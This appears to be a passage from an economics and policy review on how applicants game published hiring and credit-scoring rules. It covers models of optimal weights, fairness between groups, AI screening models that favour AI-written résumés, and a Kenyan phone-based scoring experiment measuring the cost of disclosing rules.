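A firm that estimates the weight from data collected before applicants had a reason to game the input will choose a weight of 1 and do no better than if it ignored the input. If it keeps refitting as applicants adjust, it can settle at 0.68, where refitting on new data gives the same weight again. A weight of 0.59 is better still. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 does almost no direct harm, because 0.68 is the best weight for the data the firm has at that point, and it improves the data by discouraging some gaming.

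A firm that sets the weight at 0.59 will be tempted to raise it, because the data that come in at that weight are good enough to justify 0.74. If it does, the gaming comes back. Wang's firm faced a similar temptation when it promised jobs to only 90% of educated applicants. A lower weight discourages gaming only if applicants know about it, so a firm has a reason to publish its weights as well as its inputs. Competition makes a low weight harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik point out that if many banks use the same data, a bank that deliberately underuses them falls behind the others, so they expect a competitive market to end up at the equivalent of 0.68. They suggest that government intervention could improve on this. A disclosure duty alone would not, because it requires the firm to reveal its weight but not to lower it.

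The result depends on applicants differing in gaming ability. If they all had the same ability, the firm could subtract the same amount from everyone, as it could when every bookkeeping applicant added exactly eight points. The advice can also reverse if gaming ability is useful in the job. With the numbers above, the firm should set the weight above the level at which refitting stops if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what it wants to predict. This may apply to an agency hiring someone to write sales letters with AI, or to a school that uses a test partly to get pupils to study.

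### Weights across several inputs

Most rules use several inputs, and applicants can game some more easily than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an agency that sees all the inputs and passes on only a score, as Fair Isaac does for lenders. In one of Ball's examples, a borrower can lower the share of her credit limit that she uses by spreading her spending over more cards, which does not make her any more likely to repay. She would find it much harder to change the length of her credit history.

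Extending the previous example shows what the agency does. Suppose a borrower's quality is the sum of two unrelated parts, each with a variance of 1. A separate input measures each part. Borrowers can game the first input as before but cannot change the second.

| Arrangement | Weight on the gameable input | Weight on the fixed input | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender sees both inputs and makes no promises | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
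| The lender sees only the agency's score | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| The lender commits to its weights | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The agency gives the fixed input more weight than is statistically justified because it cannot control how the lender reads the score. If it used weights of 0.59 and 1, the lender would find that each extra point on the score goes with about 1.08 points of extra quality, and would respond more strongly to every point. That would restore part of the reward for gaming. Raising the weight on the fixed input keeps the score correct on average, so the lender has no reason to reinterpret it.

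Ball finds, under some further restrictions, that the agency should underweight an input more if borrowers differ more in how easily they can distort it. The agency should also underweight an input more if it is more informative about quality, presumably because the agency would otherwise weight it heavily and borrowers would game it a lot.

Ball also concludes that the lender prefers the score to "full disclosure", which in the model means giving the lender each applicant's separate inputs. With those inputs, the lender would choose its own weights, and the benefit of the agency's restraint would disappear. Applicants in the model already know the rule, so this result is not an argument against telling them about it.

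### Hiring on credentials alone

In these models, the firm puts less weight on an input that applicants can game, but still uses it. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) describes conditions under which the firm should give such an input almost no weight, however well it designs its rule.

The firm in the model hires a fixed share of its applicants. It can see their credentials and work history, but it also cares about qualities these don't show, and it can ask for materials such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. An applicant can make her materials look better than she is, which takes less effort the greater her gaming ability. The firm publicly commits to a rule that gives the chance of being hired for every combination of credentials and materials, and applicants see the rule before they write anything. The firm can choose any such rule, including one that uses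 lotteries. The result therefore applies to a firm that fully discloses its rule and follows it.

Two applicants with the same credentials show why materials lose their value. Suppose the job is worth 1 to each of them, and exaggerating reduces an applicant's payoff by the square of the exaggeration divided by gaming ability. One applicant has one more unit of hidden quality, and her rival has ten more units of gaming ability. The rival can produce any materials the better applicant finds worth producing, with little extra effort. Qian and Yu prove that no rule can then make the better applicant's chance of being hired more than (1/10)², or one percentage point, higher than her rival's. If the gap in gaming ability were only two units, the limit would be 25 percentage points. As gaming ability varies more across applicants, large gaps become common. Materials then have almost no influence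 on who gets the job, and the firm does best by hiring on credentials and work history.

A tool that helps everyone equally does not have this effect. If gaming ability rises from between 1 and 2 to between 100 and 101, the firm can ask for correspondingly better materials and learn about as much as before. The problem arises when ability ranges from 1 to 101. It is unclear whether AI will raise everyone's ability equally or widen the range. Cui and colleagues found that in the tool's first months on Freelancer, about 47% of workers used it for fewer than a tenth of their bids and 26% used it for more than nine tenths, so a well-tailored letter could reflect care or just regular use of the tool. But they also found that the tool helped weak writers most. Qian and Yu assume that gaming ability is unrelated to hidden quality among applicants with the same credentials, though they acknowledge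 evidence that AI may help the weaker ones more. If everyone eventually uses equally good tools, the differences may shrink. Even then, the firm can raise its demands only if applicants can still score higher on the input, and the bookkeeping rule, for example, stops counting at five terms.

The firm's loss from relying on credentials depends on how much they reveal about a worker's value. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, that value is the worker's credentials plus four times her hidden quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm hires half of the applicants. Hiring at random would produce 1.25 per applicant in the pool, hiring on credentials 1.375, and hiring with perfect knowledge of both credentials and hidden quality about 1.76. Hiring on credentials captures only about a quarter of the possible gain over random hiring.

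Qian and Yu propose a rule with two tracks. The firm hires applicants whose credentials are above a cut-off without any submission. Some applicants below the cut-off may submit materials, and the firm hires those who meet a much higher standard. The standard is set so that even the applicant best at gaming would find it worth meeting only if her hidden quality is also good.

In the same example, consider an applicant with credentials at the 40th percentile and hidden quality of 0.95, where gaming ability among applicants like her is spread evenly between 10 and 20. Meeting the standard is worthwhile for her only if her gaming ability is within 0.4 of the maximum, so she has a 4% chance of getting in this way. If she does, meeting the standard uses up at least 96% of what the job is worth to her. The whole second track adds roughly 0.001 per applicant to the 1.375 from credentials. Qian and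 Yu show that no rule does noticeably better when gaming ability is this spread out, even though the two-track rule does very little for good applicants with weak credentials.

A firm may keep asking for materials that no longer affect its decisions, because the applicants bear the burden of producing them. Suppose it hires on credentials but also demands an assignment, and every applicant with good enough credentials finds the assignment worth doing. The firm hires the same people and earns the same profit as it would without the assignment, but the applicants' effort is wasted. Qian and Yu construct a case in which this loss approaches the entire value of the jobs. If AI adds 100 units to everyone's gaming ability while the differences between applicants stay at around one unit, the firm can set an assignment that requires effort equivalent to about 95% of the job's value to each successful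 applicant.

In the model, the firm does equally well whether or not it requires the assignment. A real firm would have a reason to drop the requirement if it had to pay someone to read the assignments, but less so if software could mark them at almost no cost. Publishing the rule does not help applicants, who still have to do the assignment to get the job. An auditor could help them by checking whether the requirement ever changes who is hired.

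### Does a disclosure duty favour proxies that are easy to game?

A disclosure duty could change a firm's inputs in several ways, some of which might leave it with a rule easier to game than the secret one. Neither Freelancer study involves such a duty, so they can only show how employers respond when an input becomes easy for applicants to produce for other reasons. The models are more informative about what a firm would want to do.

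The most obvious worry is that the firm will replace each gamed proxy with another. Once every applicant copies the terms from the advertisement, the bookkeeping firm might turn to the layout of the résumé, and then to something else when applicants learn about that. Under secrecy this can be profitable, because a new proxy works until applicants discover it. In Wang's first example, the secret proxy earned the firm 0.10 per applicant. If the firm had to publish each new proxy before people applied, and applicants acted on the information, the proxy would earn nothing even in its first hiring round. A duty to publish in advance therefore gives the firm less reason to look for new proxies of this kind. The worry is more serious if the firm discloses only after it has decided, or if few applicants read what it publishes. A firm could also move its secret inputs into other scores that it sells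 alongside the published one, if the duty does not cover them.

Employers on Freelancer turned to work history, which is harder, though not impossible, to fake. Frankel and Kartik mention Amazon sellers who pay for false reviews, and freelancers could presumably do the same.

When an employer publishes its screening rule, proxies that are hard to acquire lose less of their predictive value than those that are easy to acquire. A firm that has to publish its rule may therefore ask for more credentials that are easier for better applicants to earn but don't teach them anything. Applicants bear the burden of earning these credentials.

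A duty might also lead firms to use fewer inputs, because a short rule is easier to explain. Judging by the table's figures for a single input, this can increase what applicants gain from gaming. It can also increase the firm's error. A firm that relies on one gameable input and keeps refitting its weight ends up with an error of 0.32. Suppose it adds a second input that reflects the same natural quality, and that skill at gaming one input is unrelated to skill at gaming the other. The firm then gives each input a weight of 0.45, and its error falls to 0.09, because applicants gain less from gaming an input with a lower weight and the gaming on the two inputs partly cancels out. If the same AI tool games both inputs equally well, there is no cancellation, but the error is still only 0.15 when the firm divides the weight evenly.

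How a demand for simplicity affects gaming depends on which inputs the firm drops. A simple rule can use inputs that are hard to fake. For example, the number of courses completed is easy to explain, and the firm can ask for certificates. The quality of a cover letter is hard to explain, and applicants can now improve it with almost no effort. In Qian and Yu's model, the rule that uses only credentials is about as simple as a rule can be, and applicants cannot game it.

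The models and the data give more support to the opposite shift, towards inputs that applicants cannot change. Frankel and Kartik expect inputs that are hard to manipulate to gain relative weight. The agency in Ball's model gives the fixed input more weight than is statistically warranted, and the firm in Qian and Yu's ends up relying almost entirely on such inputs. On Freelancer, reputation has become more important for callbacks, which fits the same pattern. If a disclosure duty makes some inputs easier to game, a firm that cares about accuracy should rely more on the others.

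This preserves the firm's ability to sort applicants, but Cui and colleagues warn that it may favour established workers over newcomers who have not yet had a chance to build a record. On Freelancer, according to Galdin and Silbert, workers who had never been hired there sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. A short test might help newcomers. Qian and Yu describe a concurrent paper by Ashlagi and colleagues in which AI leads a firm to rely more on experience, and a fairly inexpensive extra assessment gives good but inexperienced applicants another chance. Inputs that applicants cannot change may also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the job.

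The move also removes the main benefit that applicants could get from disclosure. If the bookkeeping firm drops the terms from the advertisement and gives their points to years in the last job, Maria cannot change her score before the deadline, even if she reads the whole rule. If it gives the points to courses, she can take one and become a better bookkeeper. Either change stops the copying. A firm that only wants to predict who is good now may have no reason to prefer the courses, but Wang's firm does, because it profits from what its workers have learned. The models of gaming by Frankel and Kartik, Ball, and Qian and Yu cannot capture this difference because applicants' quality is fixed in them.

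## Hiring when applicants have unequal means to respond

Raising the cut-off cancels out gaming only if every applicant can game equally well. But some applicants have better writing tools, pay for coaching, or know someone who has already passed the firm's screening. When these applicants come mostly from one group, publishing a rule can change which group gets the jobs.

### One cut-off for two groups

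Suppose a firm scores applicants on a scale from 0 to 100, and anyone with a true quality of 60 or more can do the job. Groups A and B each have 100 members, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The job is worth 100 to each of them. Gaming the score costs members of A 10 per point and members of B 25 per point, so members of A will raise their scores by up to 10 points to get the job, and members of B by up to 4. The firm publishes its rule and hires everyone who reaches the cut-off.

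| Cut-off | Unqualified people hired | Qualified people refused | Average cost of passing, qualified members of A | Average cost of passing, qualified members of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A: 50 to 60; B: 56 to 60 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | A: 54 to 60 | None | 2 | 5 |
| 67 | A: 57 to 60 | B: 60 to 63 | 6.1 | 15.3 |
| 70 | None | B: 60 to 66 | 12.5 | 31.3 |

A cut-off of 60 would be right if nobody gamed the rule, but because people do, it lets in 14 unqualified applicants, ten of them from group A. A cut-off of 70 keeps all 14 out, but it also excludes the six qualified members of group B who score between 60 and 66. Qualified members of group A who score between 60 and 70 still get the job, but they have to pay up to 100 to reach the cut-off.

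Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that a firm that wants to avoid mistakes will choose a cut-off between the right one for B and the right one for A, here 64 and 70. Any mistakes within that range favour A, because the firm hires unqualified members of A and refuses qualified members of B. In this example the firm makes six mistakes wherever in the range it sets the cut-off, so its choice depends on which kind harms it more. A firm that mainly wants to avoid bad hires will choose 70, and its only mistakes will then be refusing qualified members of B. Separate cut-offs of 70 for A and 64 for B would remove all the mistakes, but Hu and colleagues assume that the firm must apply one rule to everybody, since it can rarely treat people differently by group.

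The last two columns of the table show the social burden, a measure from Milli, Miller and colleagues' *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). It is the lowest cost at which each qualified applicant could pass, averaged over all qualified applicants, whether or not they would think it worthwhile. Milli and colleagues prove that a firm can't become more accurate than at the cut-off of 60 without increasing this burden. If gaming costs one group a fixed multiple of what it costs the other, a higher cut-off also widens the gap between the groups' burdens. Here the gap grows from 3 at a cut-off of 64 to about 19 at 70. Milli and colleagues conclude that the most accurate cut-off is often too high, because the firm doesn't bear the applicants' costs.

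A group can carry a heavier burden even when gaming is equally hard for everyone, if its qualified members start from lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues find that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores and repayments are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to raise a score by one point, so the data support the direction of the effect better than its size.

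### Helping the weaker group

Hu and colleagues show that making it easier for group B to respond, for example through free coaching, can leave both groups worse off, because the firm may then change its cut-off.

Suppose the firm uses a cut-off of 64 and then starts to pay half of B's costs. Members of B can now add 8 points, and the firm's best cut-offs are now 68 to 70, where it makes two mistakes instead of six. If it raises the cut-off to 70, a member of B with a quality of 66, who used to pass without gaming, has to pay 50. A member with a quality of 61, who used to get the job by paying 75, can no longer get it. Members of A face the higher cut-off without any help. Nobody in either group gains, and many lose. The firm gains if avoiding four mistakes is worth more than the subsidy, which costs 400 in total.

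The paper's own example has different numbers but the same outcome. The firm pays 44% of the weaker group's costs and raises its cut-off from about 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the subsidy it judged every member of the weaker group correctly, but afterwards it refuses some who are qualified. Hu and colleagues add that this does not always happen, and that a firm can prevent it by accepting and refusing the same people as before.

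The result also depends on the firm's initial cut-off. If it was already 70, the same subsidy would get members of B between 62 and 66 hired, halve the costs of those between 66 and 70, and hurt no applicant. So helping the weaker group is most likely to work where the firm has already raised its cut-off because of gaming by the stronger group.

### Unequal writing tools

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) studies a remedy that costs applicants nothing. In the paper's model, two groups have equally good résumés and are equally qualified, but one has access to a better language model. The tool changes a résumé's style but not its facts. Applicants don't know the firm's rule or its cut-off, but they use the tool anyway because it is almost free, and submit whichever version would score higher. The firm sets the lowest cut-off that keeps out every unqualified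 applicant, as the firm with a cut-off of 70 did.

Cohen and colleagues tested how much the choice of tool matters. For each of two job advertisements, they had eight language models rewrite 50 résumés from the right occupation and 50 from a different one. For a product manager's job, GPT-4o and other strong models raised the unqualified résumés' scores to levels similar to those of unedited qualified ones. GPT-3.5 and other cheap models made little difference. Running a résumé through the same model again also changed little.

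That last finding suggests the remedy, which is for the firm to run every résumé it receives through its own language model, score both the original and the edited version, and use the higher score. Applicants who have already used a good tool gain less from this than those who have not. Suppose qualified applicants near the cut-off pass 60% of the time with the better tool and 20% of the time with the worse one. If the firm's own edit gets half of the remaining applicants past the cut-off, the pass rates become 80% and 60%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20.

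The guarantee holds only if the firm can keep its cut-off unchanged. Cohen and colleagues prove that it can when the firm's model is no better than the best one applicants use. A better model might lift unqualified applicants over the cut-off, forcing the firm to raise it. They also prove that the gap shrinks towards zero as the firm repeats the edit with a model at least as good as the applicants' best. But the proof treats each edit as a fresh chance to pass, which fits poorly with their finding that a second edit changes little.

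They then tried the remedy on 520 technology-sector résumés, half from project managers and half from designers. The firm and a randomly chosen half of the applicants used GPT-4o, while the other applicants had a weaker tool or none.

| Job | Tool of the weaker group | Qualified applicants accepted, submitted version only | Qualified applicants accepted, better of two versions | Gap between groups, before and after (percentage points) |
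|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 → 5 |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 → 8 |
| Project manager | GPT-4o mini | 12% | 13% | 4 → 3 |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 → 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 → 8 |
| Designer | GPT-4o mini | 33% | 36% | 0 → −1 |

The remedy helped most when the weaker group had no tool. GPT-4o mini was free at the time, and people who used it were already close to those with the better model. Unequal access may therefore matter less where free tools are good and everyone uses them, though a new paid model could reopen the gap.

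Even with the remedy, the firm accepted only 11% to 38% of qualified applicants. The scoring program compares the words in a résumé with those in the advertisement, and a résumé counted as qualified if it came from the right occupation. A real firm might do better by giving style no weight. Qian and Yu recommend something similar when gaming ability varies widely, but Cohen and colleagues assume the firm has bought its scoring program and can't change it. Unlike disclosure, their remedy helps applicants who never find out what the firm is looking for.

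### Screening models that prefer their own text

When a firm uses a language model to judge résumés, an applicant may also benefit from having written hers with the same model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models write a new summary for each one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary of a person with the human-written one and picked the stronger.

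After adjusting for length, tone and other text features, Xu and colleagues report that the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own version. These figures are differences between selection rates. GPT-4o's 82% means that it would choose its own version in about 91 of 100 comparable pairs. The three models they checked against human raters also tended to choose their own version when the raters thought the human one was better. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote for themselves. The disadvantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting, so it could well affect bookkeepers.

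The evidence that models prefer their own text to that of other models is weaker. With the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek's over its own. With human ratings as the measure of quality, none of these preferences was statistically significant. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for AI writing in general.

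These models are now well behind the best ones, but newer work has similar findings. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that screening models largely favor the same writing models. Models that applicants run on their own computers do worse, and self-preference adds to the top models' advantage. Screening models differ considerably in how much the applicant's choice of writing model affects their judgement.

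Xu and colleagues recommend that firms disclose whether they screen with AI and what safeguards they use. Naming the model would go further. If the firm keeps the name secret, applicants who happen to use the same model have an unplanned advantage. If the firm names a model that anyone can use for free, other applicants can switch to it and catch up, but people who write their own résumés or never read the notice remain at a disadvantage. If the model requires a subscription, applicants who can afford one learn which to buy. Switching models doesn't make anyone a better worker in either case. And if screening models mostly favor the same tools' writing, applicants can gain much of the advantage by using a top-ranked tool, even without knowing which model the firm uses.

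Naming the model is more useful to outsiders, who can then test it with pairs of résumés as Xu and colleagues did. The firm can reduce the bias without help from applicants. An instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, and a majority vote with two small models cut it to 30%. The firm could combine this with the remedy of Cohen and colleagues and rewrite every résumé with its own screening model, so that every applicant has a version in the style the model favors. The benefit is uncertain because Cohen and colleagues' experiment used a scoring program that compares words.

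### Learning a secret rule from friends

When the screening rule is secret, applicants learn about it from people they know. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models two groups, each of which works out the rule from the inputs and scores of earlier applicants in its own circle. If some of Maria's friends have taken bookkeeping courses and others have not, she can see that courses raise the score. Someone whose friends have never taken a course can't learn from them whether courses help, and if she is cautious, she won't take one.

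Changes to the inputs can be real improvements in this model, and the firm wants to maximize total improvement across both groups. In one example, quality depends on three inputs with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn only about the first and third inputs, and the other only about the second and third. The firm does best by weighting all three equally, because the third input, though it matters least for quality, is the only one both groups can respond to. Total improvement is then 1.15, against 1.11 with the true weights. If both groups knew the whole rule, the firm could use the true weights and total improvement would be 2.

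Bechavod and colleagues prove that differences in information alone cannot make either group's quality fall, though one group may improve far more than the other. Quality can fall if the groups also face different kinds of difficulty in changing their inputs, for example because changing one input makes it harder for one group to change another. Then even a firm that tries to improve everybody can choose a rule that makes one group worse. This can't happen if everyone knows the rule and the firm uses the most accurate weights.

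The researchers also simulated the model with Taiwanese credit data and US census data, dividing people by age, education, marital status or country. When both groups had the same costs, both improved, but often by quite different amounts. The largest gap was between people from Western countries and everyone else. They inferred what each group would know from statistical patterns in its data, so the results do not show what real applicants learn from their friends.

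### Who gains from publication

The argument for disclosing a screening rule is that secrecy favours insiders who already know it, but disclosure favours applicants who can act on the rule more easily. Whatever reasons firms owe applicants, the effect of disclosure on fairness between groups depends on which advantage is larger.

We can use groups A and B to illustrate the comparison. Suppose the firm has 80 jobs for the 200 applicants and sets its cut-off to fill those jobs.

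| Who knows what raises the score | Cut-off | Hired from A | Hired from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Half of A | 62.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| All of A | 65 | 45 | 35 |
| Everyone, because the firm publishes the rule | 67 | 43 | 37 |

When no one in B knows the rule, publishing it gets two more members of B hired if all of A already knows it. If only half of A knows, B loses half a job on average, and if no one in A knows, B loses three. B breaks even when 60% of A knows. That share is higher if some members of B know the rule too. For example, when 80% of A and half of B know it, A can add 8 points on average and B can add 2. A would have the same 6-point lead after publication, so publishing the rule changes nothing.

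Publication can make hiring more equal without making the weaker group better off. In the case where all of A already knew the rule, B gains two jobs, worth 200, but spends 200 on gaming. The welfare gap narrows only because A loses two jobs. B would gain overall if it were smaller than A, because its gaming would then raise the cut-off less.

A regulator judging a real market would therefore need to know how far the rule has already leaked, and to whom. Widespread paid coaching, or unusually high scores among applicants with friends at the firm, would suggest that secrecy mainly protects insiders. The regulator would also need to know how hard it is for each group to raise its scores in response to the rule. If B could add 10 points as easily as A, publishing the rule would bring both groups back to 40 jobs.

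A rule published on a firm's website may also reach mainly people who already have good advice. Milli and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in college admissions. Many high-achieving US students from low-income families don't apply to selective colleges, even though financial aid would often make these cheaper for them than other colleges. This is apparently because they have less access to information about college.

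It also matters whether applicants respond by gaming the rule or by improving. Improvement benefits the firm too, but if it is easier for group A, the difference in scores becomes a real difference in quality, which Hu and colleagues warn may be harder to challenge. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) let an outside body, such as a regulator, decide which inputs people should have a reason to improve. The firm must then choose weights that give both groups a similar incentive to work on those inputs. In their tests on census data, this requirement harms the firm most when the groups differ most on those inputs.

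The effect of disclosure can vary even between the inputs of a single rule. Copying terms from the bookkeeping advertisement takes everyone five minutes, so publishing that input mostly removes an advantage from people who already knew about it. A course takes two months, which is easier for an applicant with savings than for one who has to work. If the employer publishes the weight on courses, both applicants learn that a course is worth taking, but the one who has to work may not be able to take it unless someone else pays.

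## A phone-based score in Kenya: the cost of disclosure measured

The models in the previous sections assume how easily applicants can change each input, and their results depend heavily on those assumptions. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report a field experiment in Kenya that measured how easily people could change such inputs. An app scored participants by how they used their phones, and the researchers showed the decision rule to only some of them. On average, disclosure made the scores less accurate, but the loss was smaller when the rule's weights accounted for gaming.

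### An app that imitated a lender

Around the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a small loan outstanding from a phone app. Lenders' apps collect data on how applicants use their phones and turn it into a credit score. Lenders keep their scoring rules secret, but this doesn't always protect them from fraud. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who spent several months working out one lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a single day.

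The researchers worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi, which recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants agreed to install an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about their phone use, such as the number of calls they made and how often they charged the battery. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. One Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.

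For the first 19 weeks, the app paid participants either a flat amount or a reward for a single phone behavior, for example 12 shillings for every call they received. In the last eight weeks, it offered up to 1,000 shillings ($10) to those who used their phones like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. Other targets included intelligence, measured with a pattern test, and being married. A formula added up points for phone use, and the app paid participants the total in shillings, with a minimum of 50.

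Each week a computer randomly chose each participant's target, whether the formula used standard weights or weights adjusted for gaming, and whether the participant saw the formula. Those who did not see it learned only the target and the maximum reward. The others read a sentence such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make" for each input, and could try out different amounts on a calculator with sliders. Every formula had at most three inputs, partly so that it would fit on a small screen. Participants who had seen a formula for a target were never later assigned that target with the formula hidden.

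### Choosing weights that allow for gaming

The standard rule came from LASSO, a common statistical method that selects a few inputs and shrinks their weights. This rule assumes that people will keep using their phones as before. To design the adjusted rule, the researchers had to predict how people would respond to untried weights.

The researchers measured each participant's natural phone use during the weeks with flat payments. They used the weeks with a reward for one input to estimate how strongly people respond to money, and therefore how hard they find it to change that input. A program then used these estimates to search for the weights that would predict the target best after everyone had responded to them.

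In the simplest version of the model, changing an input by d units costs a person ½cd², where c measures how hard the input is to change. After d units, the next one costs about c × d and earns her an amount equal to the input's weight. She stops when the two are equal, so she changes the input by its weight divided by c.

Suppose an app uses two inputs, texts and calls. The right payment for a person rises by $1.50 for each extra text she naturally sends in a day and by $1 for each extra call she naturally makes. Half of the users naturally send one text more than the average and half send one fewer. Calls vary in the same way, independently of texts. Half of the users never change their phone use for money, and for the other half, c is 0.5 for texts and 5 for calls. Which half a user belongs to is unrelated to how much she naturally texts or calls.

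With weights of $1.50 per text and $1 per call, a user who games sends 1.50/0.5 = 3 extra texts and makes 1/5 = 0.2 extra calls, which raises her payment by $4.70. Everyone else gets the right amount. To measure the typical error, we square the difference between each user's actual and right payments, average the squares and take the square root.

| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Typical error after gaming |
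|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1.50 | $1.00 | $3.32 |
| Standard, minus the average gain from gaming | $1.50 | $1.00 | $2.35 |
| Same payment for everyone | 0 | 0 | $1.80 |
| Calls only, minus the average gain | 0 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Adjusted, minus the average gain | $0.70 | $0.90 | $0.99 |

The standard rule does worse than one that ignores phone use. Subtracting the average gain helps, but it overcorrects for users who don't game the rule and undercorrects for those who do. The adjusted rule cuts the weight on texts by more than half and the weight on calls by only a tenth. Dropping texts entirely, as firms often do with an input they distrust, increases the error by half, because a text count that some people inflate still contains information.

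Users who game the adjusted rule also waste less effort, worth $0.57 per user compared with $2.35 under the standard rule.

Frankel and Kartik give the same reason for underweighting gameable inputs; here it is applied to many inputs whose gaming costs have been measured. Repeatedly refitting a standard rule instead is unreliable. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule refitted on only the latest data switched back and forth between two sets of weights and predicted badly every time. Refitting on all the data collected so far worked nearly as well as the adjusted rule, but only after several rounds of mistakes.

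### Which inputs people changed

Participants responded to rewards for single inputs, and responded far more to some than to others. The table converts the estimated costs into the weekly change the model predicts if the app pays one cent per unit.

| Input | Predicted change in a week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 0.5 |
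| Number of different people who send texts | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap to send, and it is easy to persuade a friend to reply. Participants found it harder to get more people to contact them. They also found it harder to change complex measures, such as how much their texting varied from day to day, than simple counts. The estimates for individual inputs are imprecise. For example, a direct comparison of weeks with and without a reward suggests about 25 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.

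The adjusted rule for income used these differences. The standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule paid 0.54 cents per call and cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It also replaced the number of texts received with the number sent or received in the evening, which is somewhat harder to change.

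Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their phone use as someone at the 10th. The researchers could explain little of this variation. Of the personal characteristics they tried, self-reported technical skill explained the most, but people who called their skills advanced found gaming only 9% easier on average. This gap is much smaller than in the example of groups A and B, where gaming was two and a half times as hard for one group as for the other. So in this sample most of the unfairness from gaming would be between individuals, and a lender could not easily tell in advance who would benefit.

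### Accuracy with and without disclosure

Björkegren and colleagues measure a rule's performance by the typical error in its payments, in dollars. For each participant, they calculated the payment she should have received given her actual characteristics. This was $10 or nothing for a yes-or-no target such as being married, while for income it rose with earnings, up to $10 for the top tenth of the sample. They compared this correct payment with the one the formula produced from her phone use that week.

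| Targets | Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| All | Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Income only | Standard | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income only | Adjusted | $3.53 | $3.48 |

Across all targets, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed adjusted one would raise a firm's error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Adjusting the weights therefore removes 59% of the error that disclosure adds. This estimate has a standard error of 18.7 points, so the true reduction could plausibly range from about a fifth to nearly all of the added error.

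The 9.3% compares the disclosed adjusted rule with the secret standard rule, which is the right comparison for a firm that uses a standard rule today and must start disclosing its rule. If the firm already used the adjusted rule in secret, disclosure would raise its error by 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13. The adjusted rule did at least as well as the standard one even when both were secret, so a firm in this setting would have lost little by adopting it even without having to disclose.

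These percentages measure how much the error grows, not how much of the rule's usefulness is lost through disclosure. Phone use predicted some of the targets very weakly. For intelligence, about half of the participants should have received $10 and half nothing, so paying everyone $5 would have given an error of $5. In the researchers' model, the standard rule has an error of $4.97 when kept secret. Disclosure would raise the error to $4.99, a tiny percentage increase that would still erase about half of the rule's small gain from phone data.

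The size of these percentages also depends on the error measure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they originally planned to report the average squared error without taking the square root. On that measure, the pooled 23% would become about 51% and the pooled 9.3% about 19%. The ranking of the rules would stay the same, but a firm arguing for secrecy and a campaigner arguing for disclosure could each choose the figure that suits their case.

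### How firm the 23% is

When Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2019) registered the trial under the title *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, they listed three questions, including whether disclosed rules are easier to game. This makes it less likely that they chose the question to fit the results. But the size of the effect they found depends on several decisions they made during the study.

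For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by less than 4%, and the difference between the standard and adjusted rules, when both were disclosed, was not statistically significant. The average increase in error across all eight targets was much higher, probably in part because of which targets were chosen. Four of them measured phone activity, such as the number of texts a participant had sent in her first week. Phone use presumably predicts these much better than it predicts income, so the rules could give texts and calls larger weights, and people had more to gain from gaming them. The researchers also preferred targets for which the standard and adjusted rules differed clearly. They acknowledge in the appendix that such targets tend to be more sensitive to gaming than a random selection.

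The figures have also changed between versions of the paper. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), the standard rule lost 17% under disclosure and the adjusted rule lost 6%. The experiment was the same, so the difference must come from the analysis. The two sets of figures are fairly close given the standard errors, and in both, the adjusted rule loses much less.

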